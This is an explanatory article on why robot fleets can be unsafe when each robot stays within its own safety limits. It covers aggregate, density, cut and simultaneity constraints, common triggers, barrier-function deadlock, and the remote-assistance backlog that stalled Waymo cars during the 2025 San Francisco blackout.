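# Hazards of robot fleets that per-robot safety limits cannot detect

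## What a robot's own safety limits check

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share an operator, software or a dispatcher, such as driverless taxis, drones, pavement delivery robots or warehouse carriers. Engineers have mostly made these robots safe one at a time, by limiting how fast each one moves, how hard it pushes and how close it comes to people. These limits address harm that one robot can do alone, but some harm arises only when many robots act together. A driverless car that stops in its lane delays the traffic behind it, but three hundred that stop within the same few minutes can close a district to ambulances, even if each car is doing what its designers intended.

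The limits on a single robot define its safety envelope, the set of states and actions that its designers allow. These limits depend on how the robot could hurt someone.

In a warehouse the obvious danger is a heavy machine running into a person. Amazon uses a floor robot named Proteus, which moves carts of close to 400 kilograms around employees in the dock areas of 25 American fulfilment centres. A robot of this kind typically slows when someone comes near, because its stopping distance has to stay shorter than the gap. With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and braking rate $a$, the stopping distance is

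$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.86 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and 0.16 metres from 0.5 metres per second. If a person is standing half a metre ahead, only the lower speed is inside the envelope. Designers then add a margin for sensor error and for the steps the person may take while the robot is stopping.

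An arm that shares a workbench with people touches things as part of its job, so a minimum distance would make it useless. Its safety limits cap force instead. The arm estimates how hard it is pressing from joint sensors or motor current, and it stops or backs off above a threshold. Safety standards set a lower threshold for contact with a face than with a hand. Controlling force also protects goods. Amazon's Vulcan arm has to push items aside in crowded storage bins without crushing them, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's warehouse robots.

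An automated vehicle that cannot continue safely enters a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. Robotaxis do this when their software cannot interpret a situation. *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) recounts that Waymo's cars stopped where they were when traffic signals went dark during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Stopping is usually safe for a single vehicle because a stationary car is very unlikely to run anyone over, but it can be dangerous on a level crossing or across a fire station's exit.

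### From the command to the motors

A robot's onboard safety layer enforces the envelope. It is the last stage before the motors, and it applies the same limits whatever the controlling software or remote AI model commands.

In a warehouse, the fleet manager is at the top of the chain. It is the software that assigns tasks, routes and charging to the robots. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) describes one that ran 100 robots of different types on a map with 5,839 points and 19,670 connections. Every ten seconds it processed each robot's state, updated the unfinished parts of the robots' paths, resolved new conflicts and authorised the stretches they could drive next. Path planning took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds per round. The robots completed about 30,000 tasks over several days.

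Suppose such a fleet manager uses the building's wireless network to authorise one robot to carry a shelf twenty metres down an aisle. Navigation software on the robot turns the path into speed and steering commands many times a second. Before each command reaches the motors, the safety layer checks it against the envelope, using the scanners' current readings. If the aisle is clear, a command of 1.5 metres per second goes through unchanged. If a worker steps out ahead, the safety layer slows or stops the robot without authorisation from the fleet manager. The fleet manager may not register the event until its next round, when the robot appears as behind schedule.

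The chain is the same when an AI model issues the command. Robotics foundation models are large neural networks that let general-purpose machines, such as humanoids and arms, do many different tasks. *ROSA* (2026), which presents a system for running such models for factory robots, gives packaging, sorting, inspection and help with assembly as examples. The next version of Amazon's Proteus will similarly take instructions from employees in ordinary language and work out priority, route and timing. Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. A model that interprets ordinary language can fail in ways nobody anticipated, which is a good reason to leave the last check to a simpler mechanism that does not depend on the model or the network.

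The safety layer computes $u = S(x, o, c)$, where $x$ is the robot's own state, $o$ represents the nearby objects its sensors detect, $c$ is the command, and $u$ is what the motors receive. The safety check can depend only on $x$, $o$, and $c$.

| Quantity | Can the onboard safety layer observe it? | Where the information exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot's own speed, force and position | Yes | On the robot |
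| People and objects within sensor range | Yes | On the robot |
| Another robot close by | Yes, as an obstacle | On the robot |
| The current into the robot's own battery | Yes, if designers include it | On the robot |
| How many other robots received the same command | No | Fleet manager or model server |
| Where the rest of the fleet is | No | Fleet manager |
| What all the robots together draw from the grid | No | The site's electricity meter |

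If the fleet manager sends a hundred robots the same order to return to the charging area, each robot's safety layer may find a permitted speed, a clear path and nobody in the way, and correctly approve the order. But no layer checks whether it is safe for all hundred robots to be in the charging area at once.

Engineers could in principle send the missing numbers to each robot by radio, but the robot's final safeguard would then depend on a link that sometimes fails, which a separate onboard layer is meant to avoid. Designers therefore commonly divide the work between the robots and a central planner. In the warehouse that *CARVS* (2026) uses as its model, each robot carries a laser scanner, works out its own location, continuously transmits its position to the planner and is responsible for avoiding people. The paper treats collisions between robots and workers as negligible and leaves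 them out of the planning problem, which is reasonable for a study of congestion. Under this division, information about the whole floor collects in software designed to move goods quickly, while the system with authority to stop a robot can sense only a few metres around it.

### When a robot needs help

A robotaxi that has stopped because it cannot continue safely may need a person's help to get moving again. Operators provide this help through remote assistance, in which staff answer a robot's requests but do not drive it directly. For example, a car stuck behind a parked lorry might send its camera images and ask whether it may cross the centre line. If the assistant says yes, the car plans and drives the manoeuvre itself, with its safety layer still active. The press often calls these assistants teleoperators, a word that also covers people who steer vehicles remotely.

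Passengers in an empty-looking car can easily miss the human work behind it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that robotaxis are highly automated but have many human components behind the scenes. Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that more cars will require more of these people.

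Factories and warehouses also keep people on hand to help robots. *ROSA* describes operators who can intervene when a robot fails to complete an action, meets something uncertain or reaches a safety-critical state. Handing over a job is safe for the robot itself, but it may create extra work for the rest of the fleet. Huxiu reports that Amazon's Vulcan arm attempted 5,157 extractions from storage bins from January to March 2025 and succeeded in 4,690, or 90.9%. The arm's planning software also failed on about 19.4% of requests, which then went to people, and shelves had to make additional trips as a result. These trips caused only some congestion, but a force limit on the arm could not detect it because the extra traffic was elsewhere on the floor.

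### An AI model for a whole fleet

The software that directs a fleet increasingly includes learned models. The largest example is Amazon's DeepFleet. When announcing it in mid-2025, Amazon said the model would coordinate robots across its warehouse network and improve their travel time by 10%.

The technical paper from Amazon Robotics, *DeepFleet* (2025), has the more modest aim of predicting how robots will move. It treats a warehouse floor as a network of locations where robots carry out tasks from a central coordinator. At each moment a robot has a position, a heading, a goal and sometimes a load. Amazon trained four neural networks of different designs on records of real robot movement to forecast what the robots would do next. The idea comes from chatbots. A language model learns a good deal about language by predicting the next word, and Amazon expects a model to learn how traffic flows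 by predicting robot locations, according to Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*.

The researchers tested the networks on seven days of data from seven floors that they had held back from training, and ran each forecast 60 seconds ahead. One of their measures was congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{t_{\text{total}} - t_{\text{free flow}}}{t_{\text{total}}},$$

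where $t_{\text{free flow}}$ is how long the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. The best network overall used only each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours. Its forecasts were off by 8.7 metres in position on average, after alignment in time, and by 3.4% in congestion delay. A network nine times its size, which handled the whole floor as an image, missed the congestion delay by 187%.

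Congestion delay is a useful measure because it is a property of the fleet. A robot alone on the floor has zero delay by definition, however badly it drives. *DeepFleet* attributes congestion, deadlocks and waves of stopped traffic to the coupling between hundreds of robots, and a model that forecasts them could help a fleet manager avoid them. The paper presents this use as a goal, but its experiments measure only forecasts and do not test a model directing robots, so the only support for the 10% improvement is the company's announcement.

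### Fleet sizes in 2026

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Stumpf reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week.

The number of cars in one place matters more for fleet hazards than national totals. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites a September 2026 Bloomberg breakdown of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The San Francisco service area was over 330 square miles and the Los Angeles one over 120. Taken at face value, those figures give roughly four cars per square mile in San Francisco and seven or eight in Los Angeles. Fewer are on the road at any one time, because some are always parked or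 charging.

Warehouse fleets are far bigger. Amazon has more than a million robots. Most of them transport goods, and only several thousand are arms that handle items, according to an October 2026 Huxiu report on an interview with Amazon's robotics chief, Scott Dresser. Amazon spread its first million robots over more than 300 sites, an average of around 3,000 per site. Fleets elsewhere can be much smaller, like the 100 robots in the example above.

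The numbers for pavement robots are closer to those for robotaxis. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026) reported that the company had more than 3,000 delivery robots in April 2026, making over 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 40 per robot. The count may have changed since, because Starship Technologies (2026) announced in June that it would wind down its operations on American university campuses and concentrate on delivering groceries and hot food in cities.

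### Where the subject begins

A fleet hazard, in the strict sense, is a harm that appears only in the group while every robot stays within its own limits. This excludes cases where robots break their own limits, even if several do so on the same day. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Sataua reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited that event, and another in which a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The closure event was not a fleet hazard in the strict sense, even though three cars with the same software made the same mistake. One car in a closed work zone is enough to endanger the people working there, and a better check on the individual car would have dealt with that danger.

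A hazard comes from the fleet rather than from a single robot if removing all the robots but one eliminates the harm. For example, when two warehouse robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, each detects an obstacle and waits for it to clear. They correctly avoid a collision, and neither exceeds any limit, but together they block the aisle. Neither would have stopped if it had been alone.

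## Why individually safe robots can form an unsafe fleet

The blocked aisle has the same structure as much larger fleet hazards, and a few symbols are enough to describe it. Let $x_i$ be the state of robot $i$: its position, speed and load, and whatever its sensors detect nearby. Its safety envelope is a condition on that state alone,

$$g(x_i) \le 0,$$

while the safety of the fleet depends on all the states together,

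$$G(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N) \le 0.$$

Checking every robot separately guarantees that $G \le 0$ only if all combinations of permitted states satisfy it, and often some do not.

Suppose a bridge can carry 20 tonnes and each robot weighs 1.5 tonnes. Thirteen robots weigh 19.5 tonnes and can cross together, but a fourteenth brings the load to 21. The fourteenth is no heavier or faster than the rest, so a weight or speed limit strict enough to keep it off the bridge would keep all the others off too. Checking the robots in smaller groups would not reveal the overload either, since every pair weighs only 3 tonnes and even every group of thirteen is within the bridge's limit.

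*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) defines the arity of a safety constraint as the number of robots whose states affect it. A speed limit has an arity of one, and a minimum distance between two robots has an arity of two. The arity of the bridge's limit is the number of robots that might cross it.

### Four kinds of fleet constraint

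The bridge is an example of a hazard that depends on a total. Each robot contributes an amount $q_i$, such as its weight or the power it draws, and the sum must stay within a capacity $C$, so $G = \sum_i q_i - C$. It makes no difference which robots contribute.

Density depends on where the robots are as well as how many there are. Thirty robots spread over a warehouse floor of 3,000 square metres have 100 square metres each. If they all gather in a loading bay of 60 square metres, they have two square metres each. Here $G = \max_A \, n(A)/|A| - \rho$, where $A$ ranges over places such as rooms, junctions or street blocks, $n(A)$ is the number of robots in a place, $|A|$ is its area and $\rho$ is the highest acceptable density.

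A cut is a set of robots that together block every path between two points. If a building has three exits, three robots waiting in the same doorway leave two exits open, but one robot in each doorway blocks them all. Both arrangements have three robots, and the denser one is less harmful, so limits on total or density cannot detect the blockage. If $r$ is the number of paths still open, the constraint is $G = 1 - r(x_1, \dots, x_N)$.

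Simultaneity hazards depend on when robots act. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis makes one ten-minute stop a day. About seven cars are stopped at any moment if the stops are spread evenly over the day, but all 1,000 are stopped at once if the stops begin in the same minute. Here $G = n(t, t+\Delta) - k$, where $n$ counts the robots that act within a period of length $\Delta$ and $k$ is the number that the surroundings can absorb.

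### Dividing a shared limit among the robots

Local limits can sometimes enforce a limit on the total. If the capacity is $C$ and there are $N$ robots, designers can give each robot a budget of $C/N$. The total then cannot exceed $C$, and no robot needs information about the others.

Charging power suits this method because a robot can measure and reduce its own draw. Suppose 100 robots share a supply of 300 kilowatts, and each works for nine hours and then charges for one hour at 15 kilowatts. If they all charged together, they would draw 1,500 kilowatts, five times the limit. A budget of 3 kilowatts each keeps the fleet within the limit, but the same charge then takes five hours. Each robot now works nine hours in every 14, so its working time falls from 90% to 64%. On average, about 36 robots are charging and drawing a total of 107 kilowatts, which leaves nearly two thirds of the supply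 unused. In general, when $n$ of the $N$ robots need the resource, equal budgets let them use only $n/N$ of it.

The budgets also depend on $N$ staying fixed. If the operator buys 50 more robots and gives them the same 3-kilowatt limit, the fleet can draw 450 kilowatts, and every robot still passes its check.

Weight is harder to divide. If 40 robots use the bridge, each one's share of the weight limit is half a tonne, which is less than a robot weighs, so none may cross. The site could instead give 13 particular robots permanent permission. That is safe and can fill the bridge, but the other 27 can never cross. Letting robots pass permissions to one another would fix this, but the site would need a mechanism to track which robots hold them.

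A local rule to prevent cuts would forbid robots from stopping in any doorway. This would rule out many harmless stops, and a robot that breaks down in a doorway would stop there anyway. To keep robots from acting simultaneously, designers can give each one its own time slot. This works for actions that can wait, such as starting a charge or downloading software, but not for safety stops, because a robot that detects a person ahead has to stop immediately.

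Operators can avoid much of the waste by overbooking. In the charging example, they could let every robot draw the full 15 kilowatts, on the assumption that few will charge at once. The supply can serve 20 robots at that rate, and on average only ten are charging. If the robots' charging times are independent, more than 20 charge at once only about 0.08% of the time. But if all 100 robots finish a shift at the same moment, they all plug in together.

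### The effect of a common trigger

A common trigger is one event, command or fault that makes many robots act the same way at the same time. It can make a hazard far larger even when it doesn't change how often any one robot acts.

Take two fleets of 1,000 robots in which every robot spends 0.1% of its time at a standstill. In both fleets the average number of stationary robots is one. Suppose that ten at once would cause harm. If the robots stop independently, the probability of finding ten or more stationary at a given moment is

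$$\sum_{k=10}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k}\, 0.001^k \, 0.999^{1000-k} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 1 in 10 million. If all the robots stop together, the probability is simply 1 in 1,000. Over a year of continuous operation, the independent fleet spends about three seconds in the dangerous state, while the other spends almost nine hours in it, with all 1,000 robots at a standstill.

An inspector cannot tell these fleets apart by testing one robot, even for years. A robot from either fleet is at a standstill 0.1% of the time, so both fleets meet a requirement that each robot be available 99.9% of the time. Halving each robot's time at a standstill makes the dangerous state more than 600 times rarer in the independent fleet but only twice as rare in the fleet that stops together.

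Real fleets are somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk that many robots stop at once. Suppose 99% of the time each robot spends stopped is due to causes specific to that robot, and 1% is due to a trigger that stops the whole fleet. The probability that ten or more robots are stopped at once is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly a hundred times what an engineer would calculate by assuming that the robots stop independently.

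Comparing the logs of just two robots reveals much more than studying one. Two independent robots are both stopped one millionth of the time, compared with one thousandth in the fleet that always stops together and about 11 millionths in the mixed fleet. But logs only contain triggers that have already happened, so if the whole fleet stops once every two years, a six-month pilot will probably not include a fleet-wide stop.

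### Collision avoidance, a local rule that protects the group

Some group properties do follow from local rules, and collision avoidance is the best-studied example. Many researchers enforce it with a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the robots' states that is positive when they are safe and zero at the edge of danger. A filter then permits only commands that keep

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h^3,$$

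where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This is the version that Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative.

For two robots a distance $d$ apart, they choose

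$$h = \sqrt{2(a_1 + a_2)(d - D)} - c,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the robots' maximum braking rates, $D$ is the minimum separation and $c$ is the speed at which they are closing on each other. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time if both brake fully. For example, two robots that each brake at 2 metres per second squared and must stay half a metre apart may close at up to 4 metres per second when they are 2.5 metres apart, but only at 2 metres per second when they are 1 metre apart.

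The constraint covers a pair of robots, so they have to share it. Wang and colleagues divide the full constraint between the two robots in proportion to their braking ability. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) also splits responsibility into two parts that sum to one. These shares are local budgets again, but for a pair instead of the whole fleet. Each robot then chooses the permitted command closest to the one its navigation software requested.

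The guarantee extends to any number of robots because a fleet is free of collisions exactly when no pair collides. Each robot needs to consider only others close enough to hit, which its sensors can detect. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, three small robots and a larger one with a quarter of their braking ability swapped places across a rectangle. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four arrived without a collision. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* describes how the Robotarium (2016), a laboratory that outside researchers operate remotely, passes their commands through such a filter so that their code cannot crash its robots. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) similarly proves that a group of robots that learn by trial and error stays safe if every robot starts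 in a safe state, can evaluate its own collision constraints from what it observes locally, and enforces them.

However, the filter does not guarantee that the robots get anywhere. A robot that stands still for ever satisfies every distance constraint. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, call a robot deadlocked when its filter outputs zero speed although it has not reached its goal. They prove that two robots facing each other on a line, each with its goal beyond the other's starting point, always end up this way, however strongly each one is steering for its goal. With the barrier function in their analysis, each robot may approach the other at no more than

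$$\frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D^2)}{4d},$$

which shrinks to zero as $d$ approaches $D$. The desired motion is straight ahead, so nothing in the calculation pushes either robot sideways. They come to rest at the minimum separation, exactly on the boundary of the safe set.

Three real robots also deadlocked under these controllers, and the researchers had to intervene by hand. A small random push can free the robots, but they may get stuck again. Grover and colleagues designed a procedure that provably gets robots out of deadlock without a central controller, and tested it with two and three robots. They also cite a 2007 result by Duhaut and others that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the whole group's situation. The two results are compatible because escaping a deadlock is a different task from avoiding one.

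Even for collisions, a pairwise guarantee holds only while the robots can carry out the commands it requires, and crowding can make that impossible. A robot with many neighbours must satisfy many constraints at once, and sometimes no command meets them all. Wang and colleagues noted this in 2016, and Sah and Keshavan measured how much it depends on the way robots share responsibility. They divided responsibility to leave the most constrained robot as much room as possible. Compared with a simpler division, this cut the share of control steps without a permitted command from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and simulated runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

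### Safety as a property of the whole system

The idea that a system can fail while its parts work correctly is older than robot fleets. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal for that design. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines in midair. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

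She concludes that safety, unlike reliability, is a property of the whole system rather than of a single component. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens without knowing the plant around it, but whether opening the valve is safe depends on what else is happening at the time. In a chemical reactor she discusses, safety required a constraint on the catalyst valve and the water valve together, of the same form as $G(x_1, x_2) \le 0$.

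The book also distinguishes three kinds of system, following Gerald Weinberg, and these fit the calculations above quite well. Some systems have interactions simple enough to study in pairs, as with collision avoidance. Others have so many loosely related parts that averages describe them well, as with a fleet whose robots stop independently. Leveson is mainly concerned with the third kind, which is too complex to analyse fully and too organised for statistics. A fleet that shares software, a network and a dispatcher is of this kind, because the sharing makes the average misleading. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper mostly about healthcare, repeats the warning for tightly coupled and highly automated systems, and recommends controlling both the components and their interactions.

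Her claim that nobody can assess a component's safety in isolation seems too strong for robots if taken literally. A force limit makes an arm less dangerous to the person beside it in almost any fleet. With barrier functions, robots can also enforce some constraints on their interactions locally. Her argument does not determine which fleet properties can be enforced this way, so engineers have to examine $G$ case by case.

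*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) concludes that software agents can behave unsafely in a group even when each is provably safe alone.

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) distinguishes deterministic harm from emergent harm. Deterministic harm has a traceable chain of cause and effect, such as a sensor failure that leads to a collision or an overheated brake that prevents a stop. Emergent harm comes from interactions among robots that may all be working as designed. The paper's examples include warehouse robots that deadlock, delivery robots that change how pedestrians move, and farm robots that raise yields while degrading the soil.

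The distinction is useful, but the names can be misleading. Anyone can predict the overloaded bridge, a group harm, with a simple multiplication, and Grover and colleagues' two-robot deadlock follows from a theorem. These harms are hard to catch because no check covers the whole group, and one that did would easily find some of them. Soil degradation is a different sort of example, since a single farm robot with a badly chosen goal could cause it.

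Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose to address both kinds of harm with simulation. Engineers list everything that needs protection, work out how each item could come to harm, simulate thousands of variations and train the robots' models on the results. Their worked example is a humanoid robot in a kindergarten that must place objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. The rule is sensible for one robot, but the example does not test the method on harms that several robots cause together. Simulating whole fleets could still help engineers discover dangerous combinations before deployment. Teaching each robot to avoid them is a separate problem, because the robot would have to recognise one from its own position.

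### Whether a richer envelope on each robot would be enough

The main objection to fleet-level limits is that designers could improve the envelope on each robot instead. This works for some hazards, because every robot can sometimes detect the fleet's state from its surroundings. For example, the voltage at a charging point sags as the load on the circuit grows, so a robot can measure the voltage and reduce its draw without receiving any message. A weight sensor connected to a red light could similarly keep robots from overloading the bridge, but the bridge's equipment would then set the limit and the robots would only obey it.

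Without such a signal, a better local rule is not enough. Suppose a long bridge can hold 13 robots, and a robot waits to cross it on two occasions with the same state, sensor readings and command. If 12 robots are already crossing the first time and 13 the second, the onboard safety layer still computes the same output both times. Letting the robot go overloads the bridge when 13 are crossing, and holding it back leaves a place unused when 12 are.

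Sending every robot the correct count would supply the missing input, but robots could still overload the bridge without a way to agree on which of them should go. Suppose 12 robots are on the bridge when two more arrive at opposite ends. Each correctly calculates that there is room for one more, so both enter and the load reaches 21 tonnes.

Recent research on multi-robot control has found the same need for agreement. In *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent's motion affects its neighbours, so an agent's safety condition has to include its neighbours' commands, and the agents exchange information to solve for these commands jointly. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) starts from pairwise constraints that each robot enforces for itself. In dense settings, several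 robots may enforce the same constraint unnecessarily, and some may have no permitted commands left. The paper therefore adds a layer, which it describes as inherently global, that assigns each constraint to at least one robot in the pair and broadcasts the decision.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) presents a method that prevents deadlock between robots where warehouse corridors cross. At most one robot may be in the conflict zone at a time, and the size of the zone depends on the robots' stopping distances. A table of numbers specifies how strongly each robot should yield to each other robot, which breaks the symmetry that leaves two robots waiting for each other. The paper proves that deadlock cannot occur under stated conditions on those numbers and on the robots' normal controllers. But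 the proof is for a central controller that collects every robot's state and computes all the accelerations together.

*Collective Conditioned Reflex* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that sending every emergency through one central node slows the response and creates a single point of failure, while purely local reactions coordinate the group poorly. As a compromise, each simulated robot in the study compares its actual motion with its predicted motion and sends the difference to others within radio range, which learn to keep away from robots in trouble. This made the group safer with a small loss of efficiency. The method suits a local danger such as a patch of turbulence, but a robotaxi that receives warnings only from nearby vehicles cannot detect how many others have stopped across a city.

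Designers must also decide what a robot should do when fleet data stops arriving. If it keeps operating, it loses the added protection just when the network is failing. If it stops, one network failure can stop every robot in the fleet, so a safety envelope that depends on fleet data creates a common trigger.

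## Why driverless vehicles stop together and how that closes roads

Robotaxis depend on staff outside the car to answer their requests for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send more requests than the staff could promptly answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic signals went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars encountered some dark signals as early as noon, although Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* puts the start of the outage at 1:09 p.m. and its peak about two hours later.

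A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers cross in the order they arrive. Sometimes it also asks remote assistance to confirm that crossing is safe, and waits until someone answers. Waymo added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

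Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and announced the suspension a little after 7, as Mission Local (2025) reported. Service resumed the next day.

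Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the afternoon at a hearing on 2 March 2026, saying that problems with the cars began almost immediately. The Voice of San Francisco reported that her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

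Waymo told the hearing that it had not suspended service earlier because its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Suspending rides did not clear the streets at once, because the cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, some presumably through other dark junctions.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

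One stopped car can block an ambulance. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) noted that a Waymo car did so in Austin, Texas, the day before the hearing, during the response to a mass shooting. The blocked ambulance in San Francisco therefore might not meet the strict definition of a fleet hazard, but the rest of the fleet made the blockage last much longer. Firefighters can normally phone Waymo and have someone move the car remotely, and one call might have been enough. During the blackout, the many requests from the rest of the fleet also slowed answers on that hotline.

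### What the figure of 1,500 counts

SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, and KQED also gave a figure of more than 1,500 cars. Waymo had fewer cars than that in the area. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the part of the city without power.

The figure comes from Waymo's count of 1,593 "stoppage events", which California defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of 1.9 stops for every car that entered the area, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

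It is an imprecise measure of the disruption because it leaves out stops shorter than two minutes but includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles. Waymo also cautioned that it cannot always tell whether the car really needed help unless an expert reviews each stop.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. For the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, just under 4% of 1,593, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. A Waymo spokesperson gave KQED slightly different figures, saying that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. Some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way.

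Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to disclose the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Waymo released the count three weeks later, but at the hearing it would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The average number of cars stopped at once equals the rate of stops multiplied by their average length. If the 1,593 stops were spread evenly over 11 hours and lasted five minutes each, about 12 cars would have been stopped at a time. If 1,000 of them fell between 5 and 7 p.m. and lasted 20 minutes each, the average during those two hours would have been about 167. Both scenarios are consistent with what Waymo has published.

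### How a queue for help stops a fleet

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars sends 10 requests per car each hour, and each request takes a member of staff 30 seconds. One person can answer 120 requests an hour, so answering all 8,000 would take 67 people. A staff of 20 can answer only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 5,600 an hour, or about 93 a minute.

The backlog grows at that rate only at first, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not reach the next junction and send another request. Let $W$ be the number of waiting cars, $N$ the number of cars in the area, $r$ the hourly requests from each moving car and $c$ the number of requests that staff can answer in an hour. While all the staff are busy,

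$$\frac{dW}{dt} = r(N - W) - c,$$

so $W$ settles at $N - c/r$. In the example this is $800 - 240 = 560$ cars. Only 240 are still moving, and each car that stops waits 14 minutes for a 30-second answer. The queue gets there fast, with about 350 cars waiting after six minutes and more than 500 after fifteen.

The same 20 people produce very different results as the request rate changes:

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars stopped at once, out of 800 | Time from request to answer |
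| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | Fewer than 20 | About half a minute |
| 3.5 | 114 | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 320 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 560 | 14 minutes |

At 2.5 requests per car per hour, the staff are busy about four fifths of the time, and an operator who tracked only response times would find nothing wrong. If each car makes one more request an hour, more than a hundred cars stop. This is why a procedure that worked in small outages could fail in a large one, even if the cars had not changed.

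The example's ratio of one assistant for every 40 cars is close to Waymo's. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's assistants serve several cities, though, so more of them can help when one city has trouble. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that the company can increase assistance as demand grows.

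The request rate is the larger unknown. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered Senator Edward Markey's inquiry into remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its staff intervene. Not every request stops a car for long, since Waymo's cars resolve most requests themselves before a person responds, according to Particle News' summary of the company's reply. A car at a dark junction was worse off because it had instructions to wait.

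Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, noticed in images from that night that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Suppose five Waymo cars are lined up at a dark junction, and staff answer requests from across the city in the order they arrive. If the fourth car's request comes up first, an assistant confirms that it may go, but the three cars in front block it. By the time the front car has its answer, the fourth may need to send a new request. If half of all answers were wasted this way, the 20 people in the example would free only 1,200 cars an hour. The number of stopped cars would rise from 560 to 680, and the average wait from 14 minutes to 34. Smith had seen such queues handled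 poorly elsewhere in the industry, and warned that this could create spiralling delays beyond those from a staff shortage.

He also considered two other explanations. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, so that no advice could reach the cars. Or the cars might have rejected the advice, since companies often design them to do so. In a letter that Senator Markey's office published, the driverless lorry company Aurora said its lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do it. Waymo later described a surge of requests and slow answers, which suggests an overloaded queue instead, but the cars may also have rejected some advice.

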